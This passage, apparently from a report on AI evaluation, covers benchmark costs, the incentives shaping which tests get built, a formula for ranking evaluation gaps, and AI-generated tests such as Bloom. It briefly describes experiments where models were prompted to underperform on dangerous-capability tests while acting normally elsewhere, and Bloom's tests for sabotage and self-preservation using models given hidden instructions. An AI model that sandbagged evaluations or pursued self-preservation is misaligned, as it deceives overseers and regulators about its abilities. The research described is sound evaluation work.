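*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) describes 21,730 agent runs, which cost $40,000. Comparing six agents on PaperBench, with three attempts each, would cost about $171,000. Such sums matter to a university group but hardly to a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model.

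Some of this spending is avoidable. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $171 to test scored 42%, while another that cost $1,577 scored 40%. Evaluators can also use fewer questions. Researchers have cut the cost of some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order, but for agent benchmarks they have cut it by a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best.

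Cutting questions from a benchmark can also create gaps. One method reduces MMLU, an exam set covering 57 subjects, from about 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimates scores to within about 2%. That leaves an average of fewer than two questions per subject, so the short version could rank models well but reveal almost nothing about their knowledge of a subject such as law.

Building a benchmark also takes skilled labour. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions for *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the test of things people infer at a glance, and 522 were kept. If each question took an hour to write at $60 an hour, the writing would cost about $208,000, or $400 per question kept, excluding reviewers' pay.

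Harder questions require scarcer experts. Esposito and Zhang analysed pay data for more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, the professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those whose tasks and credentials were in the top quarter for difficulty and scarcity earned 35% to 50% more. The average premium is unsurprising, because people offered less than their usual pay would probably have declined. The higher premium for difficult work is better evidence that costs will keep rising, because benchmarks need harder questions as models improve. But all the data come from one company, which has an interest in presenting expert judgment as scarce.

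### Academic builders

Machine learning researchers mostly justify a new method by showing that it beats the best previous result on a recognised benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this the field's "iron rule". This rule gives researchers a strong reason to use the same tests as their rivals. Someone who builds the first test of a neglected ability has no earlier result to beat, and other researchers have no reason to run the test until their reviewers ask for it.

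Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies and describe how this culture works against new tests. Researchers give work on datasets less status than work on models. In prominent computer vision papers, more than 70% of the benchmark datasets came from other areas of research. A benchmark may also become standard because it appeared alongside a popular model, whether or not it suits its later uses.

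The review covers only papers whose main purpose is to criticise benchmarks, many of them found by following citations from well-known critiques. It is therefore useful for learning what can go wrong with benchmarks, but not for estimating how often these problems occur.

Builders who want their tests to be widely used also have to make them easy to run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how the research organisation Epoch AI chooses benchmarks for its public collection. Epoch AI favours widely used tests of economically valuable work that models have not yet saturated, and it runs a test itself only if the test is easy to run. These rules are sensible for an organisation with limited staff, but together they make it hard for an expensive new test of a social effect to be included, and tests outside such collections have more trouble becoming widely used.

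Cost can also change what a benchmark measures. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench for groups that couldn't afford the original. It costs less than half as much because nobody runs the agent's code, so it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

### Developers

Developers choose which results to show customers. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the announcements for 139 models that eleven developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, none of which tested safety or bias. Developers usually report safety and bias results in *model cards*, more technical documents that the researchers left out, so the finding covers only the tests that companies advertise.

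Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63%) were used by only one developer each, so customers could rarely compare rival models on them. Developers also described the same test in different ways. They presented LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, as a coding test in only 54% of the announcements that used it. In others, they offered it as evidence of reasoning or of skill as an agent. Anyone who relied on these descriptions to map evaluations could mark a benchmark as covering skills it doesn't test.

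Criticism seems to have little effect on these choices. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The critique appeared just after the middle of the year, and more than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after it, roughly as one would expect if developers had ignored it.

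To learn the reasons for such choices, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September 2025 who worked on model development, evaluation or governance at for-profit and non-profit developers. One from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, directly affect business measures or are legally required. Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. The first interviewee also said that bias was not a priority and that, in the political climate of the time, "it's something we downplay".

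Fear of embarrassment can also lead to more testing. Interviewees said that companies test intensively for hate speech and other sensitive content because they see such content as a risk to their reputation. A likely reason for the difference is that a developer can reduce offensive output before release, whereas publishing an energy figure reveals energy use that it can't quickly reduce.

Some gaps stay open because organizations lack staff or information, rather than for strategic reasons. One interviewee from a non-profit lacked the staff to evaluate social impact. Another pointed out that a developer may not know its own environmental footprint, because the effect of using a given amount of electricity depends on where the data centre is, and some providers won't disclose the location.

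Ten interviews can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is. If one developer in five had a motive, ten randomly chosen interviews would miss it about 11% of the time, and these interviewees were not chosen at random. Few people outside Europe and North America responded, and small organisations were poorly represented. The interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't check a statement against the company's record, and some were describing the industry rather than their own employer. Only one person said that evaluations must serve the business or satisfy the law, though this fits the published record, in which environmental reporting became much less detailed after 2023.

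### Firms that sell tasks

Developers buy large numbers of *training tasks*, which the industry calls reinforcement learning environments. Each has a setting (such as a copy of a website), a goal and a program that scores the result. An agent benchmark has the same parts, so a firm that can build one can build the other.

The market is large. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that AI companies outsource much of this work because copying websites takes a lot of routine engineering. Scale AI, formerly one of the biggest suppliers of training data, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, cites a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such tasks in the following year, enough to pay for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard 25,000 times.

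Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives a seller's argument for high spending. Suppose that a model attempts each task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt at $15 per million:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer reuses the task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 on computing for that task, and a badly made task wastes the money. Mechanize stands to gain from this conclusion, but the logic is sound. The market won't fill every gap, however, because no developer has a similar reason to buy a test of whether its chatbot makes people lonelier.

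Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at developers and their suppliers, who said demand was first for mathematics and coding tasks, then for office work such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. The growth in office tasks shows that suppliers will enter a neglected area once customers want to pay for it.

### Public bodies

Governments could pay for the tests that no company wants, but so far they have contributed little to the benchmarks that developers advertise. About 0.4% of the authors in the collection by Baack and colleagues had government affiliations, compared with 44% from industry and 39% from universities. That share understates what governments do, because they keep many of their tests of dangerous abilities secret.

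Evaluators that work with developers also have narrow mandates. Reuel and colleagues examined reports by such evaluators, including the UK government's AI institute, but excluded them because the reports dealt with subjects such as biosecurity instead of social impact. It makes sense for a government to concentrate on weapons because it has secret knowledge that universities lack, but this leaves bias, privacy and working conditions to others.

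Evidence on budgets is mixed. Hugging Face reports that government safety institutes, like universities and journalists, are now limited more by money than by technical ability. But it gives no budget figures, and it mentions that the UK institute let agents run for millions of steps, which must have been expensive.

Upkeep is also a problem, because a benchmark needs new questions and must be rerun whenever an important model appears. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes that universities, public institutions and companies build benchmarks for their own regions, but acknowledges that there is no agreement yet on who would maintain them or pay for the computing. If a grant covers only construction, the gap could reopen after a year or two.

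### How measurement attracts more measurement

These incentives reinforce one another. Suppose researchers publish a coding benchmark that a program can score. Developers commission similar tasks for training, and scores rise. Companies advertise the improvement, which attracts customers and investors to coding products. The benchmark soon stops distinguishing between the best models, so researchers build a harder one, using the old one's software and audience. Teaching and social care have no score to improve, so they attract none of this effort, even though nobody decided to neglect them.

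There is some evidence for each link. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers have tuned language models for multiple-choice questions, the format of many benchmarks. Benchmark scores have also affected funding. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a US defence agency's speech recognition benchmark showed in 1987 that the most advanced AI was no better than simple statistical methods, which contributed to a long slump in funding. In 2012 a neural network's success on ImageNet had the opposite effect. Iranmanesh (2026) adds that the omissions are easy to overlook because the field otherwise seems to be making progress.

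Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated six developers that divided their budgets each month among research, safety and products, while simulated customers, investors, journalists and a regulator reacted to their benchmark scores. The developers gradually learned what the benchmarks rewarded. The researchers then compared published benchmarks with ones that kept their questions and the weighting of different skills secret. Secrecy brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few. This suggests that hiding the questions won't help if the benchmark measures the wrong mixture of skills.

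Dave and colleagues built a mismatch between benchmarks and customer needs into their simulation by giving reasoning and coding more weight in the benchmarks than customers give them. The simulation is therefore not evidence that real benchmarks have this mismatch. The researchers present the results as hypotheses to test.

Real developers are also less trapped than the loop implies, because they can measure new subjects when their business changes. Over 2025, announcements increasingly mentioned agent skills and gave less mention to mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

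### What competition does well

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts nearly all the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks give large companies an advantage. But he argues that critics have trouble explaining why benchmarks worked.

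According to statistical theory, test data should be kept secret. Researchers instead put it online and competed on it for years, which should have rewarded models that exploited its quirks. Yet the models that did best on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, were largely the ones that did best on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers then created a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, trained the same kinds of model on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. The scores did not carry over. Hardt concludes that competition is good at finding the better model, even when it can't show how good that model is.

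If rankings always carried over in this way, many blanks in a coverage matrix would be harmless, because a test of one ability would identify the best model for related ones. They don't always. The four agent safety benchmarks discussed earlier ranked the same models no more consistently than chance. Hardt himself sees three problems with applying the old lesson to language models:

- Some models have seen more material that resembles the test, so a worse model may simply have crammed better. He suggests giving every model the same practice before testing it.
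- Benchmarks that combine many tasks are unstable. Adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones.
- People are running out of ways to judge models that exceed their own abilities, and models make biased judges.

Competition therefore helped produce rapid progress on the abilities being measured, but Hardt's evidence gives no reason to expect the same progress on abilities that nobody competes on.

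### Difficulty, delay or lack of demand

A gap may stay open because of incentives, but it may also stay open because the ability is hard to test, researchers have not had time, or nobody wants the results.

Difficulty explains some of the gaps in social impact evaluation. Reuel and colleagues think developers report little about privacy and data labellers' working conditions because reliable methods are lacking. This explanation is more convincing for working conditions than for privacy, since outsiders had published 162 privacy evaluations of individual models. Difficulty can't explain the decline in environmental reporting, because developers had already shown they could do it.

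Developers can adopt new benchmarks quickly in areas that interest them. Of the benchmarks they highlighted in 2025, 28% had appeared that year and another 32% the year before. A gap in a commercially important area can therefore close within a year or two. But effects that take years to appear will still take years to measure, because no incentive can make them appear sooner.

People do want more tests. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study based on interviews with practitioners, counted 35 remarks about areas that needed more benchmarks and 14 about areas that had enough. But one interviewee could have made several of these remarks, and questions about gaps naturally prompt complaints about gaps. A study cited by Eriksson and colleagues provides stronger evidence. It compared what doctors wanted from AI with the available medical benchmarks and found no benchmarks for the tasks they most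 urgently wanted help with.

These users have no way to fund the tests they want. Like the health services in the accent example, a doctor who wants a test of discharge letters wants something worth far more to the whole profession than to any one member. Similarly, outside evaluators mostly study popular American and Chinese models, because those results interest the most readers, so a small country's own model may get no independent scrutiny even on well-covered subjects.

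### Gaps that closed quickly

Gaps that closed quickly help show which incentive matters, and the clearest case is planning by agents. Baack and colleagues found 12 benchmarks for agent planning in the 2025 announcements, all dating from that year, whereas only 8 of the 51 mathematics benchmarks were new. The obstacles to testing agents remained, and running the tests had become more expensive. But developers had started selling agents and needed to show customers that the agents worked.

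The developers did much of the measuring themselves. Companies created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks in the collection and used them on their own models. Just over half of those benchmarks were new in 2025. Commercial interest can fill a gap quickly, but the people who build the tests often want a particular result.

Safety benchmarks multiplied after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023, and 15 more datasets appeared in the first two months of 2024. Several incentives had changed at once, because millions of people had begun to use the systems, legislators were paying attention, and safety had become a good subject to publish on. We can't tell from the timing which of these mattered most.

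OpenAI had the idea and the skill to test for sycophancy, but promised to do so only after users noticed the fault in GPT-4o and publicly embarrassed the company. Few people will ever notice a model's energy use or the pay of the workers who labelled its data, so public embarrassment is much less likely to close those gaps.

### Pressure from law, money and outsiders

Law can require developers to run tests that have no commercial value. The EU's Code of Practice has so far had its clearest effect on researchers, since *Bench-2-CoP* and the public dashboard of systemic risks both take their categories from it. Its effect on developers is harder to establish. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published results on manipulation, one of the risks the Code covers, but either might have done so without the Code, and enforcement has only just begun.

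Legal pressure can also disappear. Dave and colleagues note that the United States required developers to report to the government under a 2023 order but dropped the requirement in 2025. Reuel and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule may produce little more than paperwork. Such a rule can even give developers a reason to make a model look weak. Eriksson and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers prompted leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on everything else. A company that wanted to stay below a regulatory threshold could do the same.

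Governments have been funding tests for longer. Machine learning benchmarks began partly as a way for government funders to decide which projects to support, and the 1987 speech test shows how much influence such a test can have. This history is good evidence that public funding can direct a field's attention, but weaker evidence that governments will fund the right tests, because those early funders wanted working technology and today's gaps mostly concern side effects.

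Insurance could work without any new law. An insurer that has to pay when an agent makes a costly mistake would have good reason to ask for test results and charge careless developers more. But it would need to know which results predict claims, and it has no past losses from which to price an engineered epidemic. Insurance is therefore more promising for frequent, moderate losses than for the most severe risks. This argument rests on incentives, not on evidence that insurers have closed any gap.

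Outside assessors who work inside a company have visibly affected what others know. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are one example, although Anthropic still controlled what METR could publish. Assessors may also depend on the developer for payment and access. Dave and colleagues note that independent evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their work, including rules on access, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

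Assessors also choose which topics to study. METR focuses on catastrophic risk, so its reports are unlikely to cover a model's energy use or its data labellers' pay, however much access METR gets.

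## Choosing which gaps to close and keeping the map current

Many empty cells in a coverage matrix are harmless, and filling all the others would be too expensive for anyone. Each added evaluation also makes the results harder to interpret as a whole, according to *From More to Better* (2026), which discusses how companies test AI products.

### A rule for ranking gaps

An empty cell becomes a priority when the harm behind it is serious and likely, little is known about it, and an affordable test could change what somebody does. A simple rule combines these considerations:

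priority = harm × likelihood × ignorance × chance of changing the decision / cost of the test

Ignorance is the share of the question that existing evidence leaves open, from 0 (settled) to 1 (nothing known). The table uses invented figures to apply the rule to three gaps that a health service might face when using an AI system on its telephone line.

| Gap | Harm | Likelihood | Ignorance | Chance of changing the decision | Cost | Priority |
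|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system mishears callers with strong accents | $2 million | 50% | 0.8 | 60% | $120,000 | 4.0 |
| The system fails to notice that a caller is suicidal | $20 million | 10% | 0.9 | 70% | $400,000 | 3.2 |
| Ten years of use weaken patients' trust in doctors | $50 million | 10% | 0.9 | 2% | $3 million | 0.03 |

For accents, $2 million × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 is $480,000, which is four times the cost of the test. The final order is the reverse of a ranking by harm alone.

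The inputs are guesses, so small differences in score mean little. If the likelihood of missing a suicidal caller were 15% instead of 10%, that gap would score 4.7 and move to the top. The service should probably pay for both tests. The study of trust scores so badly because its results would arrive long after the service had signed its contract. A six-month study that cost $500,000 and had a 20% chance of changing the decision would score 1.8, even though it would answer less of the question.

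When mapping evaluation gaps, people most easily forget to record the decision each evaluation is meant to inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before anyone builds it, and *Evaluation Cards* proposes that evaluators state which results would trigger which actions, such as a delayed release. A decision also needs people to carry it out. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm whose evaluators produced findings every two weeks for five months, while its engineers changed the live system only three times. The firm may have bundled its changes into a few releases, but if it had too few people to make repairs, hiring another engineer would have helped more than adding another test.

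The rule undervalues tests that serve as early warnings. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) starts from questions about AI's effect on the world and looks for benchmarks that would help answer them. One question is whether a system can improve at a task through repeated attempts. If it can, tests before release don't show the limit of what it will be able to do. Epoch AI therefore has models play a long board game repeatedly, and so far they have shown little or no improvement. That result changes no decision today, but a sudden improvement would. Evaluators should therefore estimate the chance that such a test will change a decision at any time during the period they expect to keep running it.

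### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Likelihood is hard to estimate from a benchmark, because a failure rate applies only to the benchmark's own prompts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the review of 210 safety benchmarks, proposes a correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real messages that fall into a category. The researchers took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. They took prevalence from *WildChat*, a collection of about a million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT. The last column below repeats the multiplication.

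| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result, per 1,000 messages | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Violence | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1.2 | 9.0 |

The results for violence and sexual content are wrong. Swapping the two prevalences gives the published numbers, since 19.4% of 5.93% is 11.5 per 1,000 and 15.2% of 0.79% is 1.2 per 1,000. That suggests the prevalences are in the wrong rows, but they match the figures Zhao and colleagues report.

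The review's appendix lists refusal rates of 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence, which shows that the main table has the right prevalences but swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results. The correct estimates are 11.5 per 1,000 for sexual content and 1.2 per 1,000 for violence, so sexual content is estimated to get through about ten times as often. Anyone who read only the main table would conclude the opposite and might pay for the wrong test first.

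Weighting can also change which model looks safer overall. The researchers say that it preserves the ranking of models, but this is true only within a category. Claude 3 Opus has an average refusal rate of 85% across the four categories, compared with 83% for the smaller of two Llama 3 models. But the weighted frequencies add up to about 20 unrefused requests per 1,000 messages for Opus and 14 for Llama, because Opus refuses fewer requests for sexual content, by far the most common category.

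These estimates depend heavily on which users' messages are used to measure prevalence. Zhao and colleagues collected theirs between April 2023 and May 2024 from anonymous users, many of them probably technology workers, and they warn that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic content. In ShareGPT, another conversation dataset, 0.08% of messages contain sexual content and 0.06% contain violence. With those figures, Haiku's estimates fall to about 0.16 per 1,000 for sexual content and 0.09 for violence, so the first is less than twice the second, rather than ten times as large.

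The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. Most real messages that a filter flags as sexual or violent are probably less extreme than prompts written to test a model's limits, and some are harmless fiction. *AIR-Bench 2024* acknowledges that refusing everything may not be ideal.

For a related calculation in the same review, researchers tested models on conversations about mental health with simulated American teenagers. For suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Weighting by use helps identify where an improvement would reach the most teenagers, but the difference in estimated burden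 isn't evidence that Claude gives better advice.

### Rare catastrophes

Ranking gaps by frequency alone would put help with a biological weapon at the bottom of almost any list, even though its expected harm can exceed that of far more common failures. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a year and lets through requests for sexual content at a rate of 11.5 per 1,000, or 11.5 million in total. If each causes $1 of harm on average, the total is $11.5 million. Suppose also that one reply a year gives real help to someone planning an attack, and that this help has a 1% chance of contributing to $10 billion of damage. The expected harm from that reply is $100 million, nearly nine times as much.

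Chat logs can't establish how often such events happen. If a search of a million messages finds no serious request for help with a weapon, the true rate could still be as high as three per million (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 a year on this service. The rate can also change quickly, since people have little reason to ask for help until a model is good enough to provide it.

The severity estimate is even less certain, so it is safer to rank catastrophic risks separately, with their own budget, than to rank them on the same scale as everyday harms. Developers can make a similar distinction when they use the results. *From More to Better* notes that a rare but damaging failure may be enough to block a launch even if average quality has improved.

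### Ways to fill a gap

| Method | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an existing test | A good test exists for a similar subject, language or setting | The adapted version may measure something else |
| Commission a new test | The ability is well defined and nothing similar exists | Cost and delay |
| Study people or incidents | The harm depends on how people use the system | Slow, and incidents include only what people notice and report |
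| Generate a test with AI | Evaluators can describe the behaviour precisely and check a sample | Errors and blind spots of the model that writes the test |

Adapting an existing test usually takes the least work, but it can introduce errors that are easy to miss. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, used AI agents to convert existing benchmarks to a common format, and four people reviewed about 270 candidates. A study of 155 attempts found that the agents' most common error was inventing a scoring rule when the original paper was vague about one. Less often, they turned a test with images or sound into a text-only test without mentioning it. If nobody noticed the change, a map would wrongly show that the test covers images or sound.

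Commissioning a new test has become more expensive. Epoch AI argues in *rip classic benchmarks* that the old way of building benchmarks is obsolete. Builders used to write short, text-only questions that were easy to grade and that experts could answer better than AI. Dropping any one of those restrictions lets builders test much that hasn't been tested, but it takes more time and money.

Some effects appear only as people use a system, so a new question set won't measure them. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) points out that organisations have little evidence of what happens after they deploy AI. A hospital could learn more about over-reliance by observing its staff for three months than by buying another benchmark. Incident reports are quicker to obtain and can prove that a failure happens, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them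 without knowing how many people used the system safely.

Whichever method they choose, evaluators should check that the result fills the gap. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a useful procedure. Before adding a benchmark to a collection, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to confirm that the answer key was right and that the questions provoked the behaviour being tested instead of merely confusing the model. The benchmark also had to differ from others on the same failure in its subject, data source, scoring or form of interaction. Without that last condition, a column can gain five marks from what is essentially one test.

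### Tests written by AI

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool from Anthropic that writes and runs tests of a chosen behaviour. The user supplies a description, with or without example conversations, and AI models do the rest in four stages:

1. One model studies the description and works out how the behaviour might appear and why it matters.
2. It invents scenarios that could provoke the behaviour, including a simulated user and any tools.
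3. A model plays the user and the tools in a conversation with the system being tested.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a further model summarises the whole set.

Gupta and colleagues created tests for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and ran them on 16 models. Designing and generating the tests took only a few days.

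To check whether such tests detect anything, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten ways and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten oddities. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. They also scored 40 conversations by hand, and the scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with theirs at 0.86. Both checks are encouraging but fairly easy. A model explicitly instructed to act strangely probably does so more plainly than one with a slight natural tendency, and they had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Claude models.

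The results also depend on which model writes and runs the test. When GPT-5 played the user, one planted oddity raised the score by about one point, compared with about six when other models played the user. Different models also wrote political questions with different slants. Two Bloom scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same configuration, which Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish with their results.

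With Bloom, people choose what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could make that choice as well. In its system, AutoBenchmark, an agent proposes a benchmark of ten research tasks, writes the scoring rules and supplies a solution to each task to prove that it is possible. Other models attempt the tasks. A reviewing model then checks whether the benchmark measures what it claims to and is correct, feasible, useful and acceptable overall. The agent revises the benchmark over ten rounds, each time starting from the hardest version that has passed every check.

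The review matters because a broken task can cause a low score, and a task that reveals its answers can cause a high one. In one draft, the answers were in files the models could read. Another used textbook programming errors that the models had probably memorised. In a third case, the agent cited a book chapter but had saved only a university's home page.

On its own, the agent produced a benchmark that was far too easy. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the process, scored on the final versions.

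| What people contributed | Subject | Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Do authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms? | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Same | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Can a model avoid research ideas that have already failed? | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Same | 84.4 |

The benefit of detailed direction is large for the first subject and modest for the second. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten tasks per benchmark and a single unaided run. The same model was also the creator, solver, grader and reviewer, so the review could easily miss a mistake that this model tends to make. Difficulty is also only part of quality, since a very hard benchmark can still test something nobody needs to know.

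Li and colleagues conclude that deciding which problems are worth testing is a judgement nobody yet knows how to delegate. A good gap map can supply much of that guidance if it describes the missing test in detail. An agent can build a test from "Does the assistant admit a booking error when the user would rather not hear about it?", but "honesty" is about as helpful as the one-sentence instruction. Someone still has to check how the agent interprets the request. *BenchMeUp* (2026) builds software benchmarks from written specifications, and almost all of its failures occur where agents must interpret the specification.

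### Keeping the map up to date

A map should give the date of its last search, and each entry should give the date of the evaluation. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) explains that standards change, so an evaluation rigorous in 2018 may have been inadequate by 2024. A test can also lose its value without changing, when models saturate it or its questions leak into training data. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) warns that checking a benchmark once is not enough, and gives the programming test SWE-bench Verified as an example. Mapmakers therefore need to re-code old entries as well as add new ones, and to mark a test as saturated or withdrawn instead of deleting it.

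A living registry, which accepts new entries continuously, is more current than a published paper but harder to cite, because its contents may change from day to day. Archiving a numbered copy every few months gives readers a fixed version to cite. Each entry should also record which version of the coding rules applied to it.

Software can do some of this work. The method in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, which looks for concepts that benchmarks never activate inside a model, takes little compute compared with running the benchmarks. Whoever maintains the map could repeat it whenever a benchmark changes, as long as the dictionary of concepts stays the same.

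*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a successor to *AIR-Bench 2024*, updates the categories themselves. Its software searches 16 government and policy sources for new rules on AI, extracts each harm that a test could cover, and either matches it to an existing risk or proposes a new one for people to review. The first update raised the number of risks from 314 to 335, adding risks such as autonomous cyberattacks and theft of a model's parameters. The software can add risks only within existing groups, so people must still make any larger changes to the structure. It also leaves out company policies, which the 2024 version included.

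Benchmark developers could save mapmakers a lot of work by stating what their benchmarks leave out. Only 34% of the safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* do so, although the review's checklist rates this as low-effort. For Errand, the website-building benchmark in the miniature matrix, two sentences would be enough: "The refusal jobs cover only fraudulent websites, in English. They do not test other crimes or users who persist after a refusal." A coder who read that could mark refusal as partly covered without opening the dataset.

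Authors find it easier to list what other benchmarks omit than what their own omits, so even a good statement of gaps tends to be incomplete. *AIR-Bench 2024* reports that the broadest of three earlier benchmarks covered 71% of the risk categories in AIR-Bench. But it does not specify which risks might fall outside the regulations and policies it used.

### Comparing maps of different dates

Suppose a map from 2024 lists four honesty benchmarks and its 2026 edition lists 16. Between editions, the mapmaker also broadened the definition of honesty and started to include company reports, so the increase may not all reflect better coverage. Recounting the benchmarks with one change applied at a time would show how much each change added.

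| Benchmarks counted | Coding rules | Honesty benchmarks | Share of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from conferences up to 2024 | 2024 | 4 | 4% |
| The same 100 | 2026 | 10 | 10% |
| The same 100, plus 20 newer ones from conferences | 2026 | 13 | 11% |
| All 120, plus 40 from company reports | 2026 | 16 | 10% |

Of the 12 additional benchmarks, six come from the new definition, three from the wider search and only three from new conference work. The share of conference benchmarks that test honesty has hardly changed. Some of the three company tests found by the wider search may be recent, so the mapmaker should check their dates before assuming the first edition missed them all.

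This comparison is possible only if the first mapmaker published the full catalogue, not just the totals. When two maps come from different teams and the older catalogue is unavailable, the safest course is to compare only the categories and sources they share, and to report no trend if the overlap is too small.

Scores also need rechecking when a benchmark's prompts change. *AIR-BENCH Live* replaced all the prompts from 2024, so it tested 14 models on both the old and the new English prompts, with the same judge and scale. A score of 1 meant that a model refused everything. Scores were 0.06 lower on average with the new prompts, but Kimi K2's fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 0.69 to 0.49. Someone who compared a 2024 score with a 2026 score could have concluded that these models had become much less safe, when only the prompts had changed.

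GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1 on both sets because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. If a company added such a filter between two editions of a map, its model would appear to have improved even though it hadn't changed.
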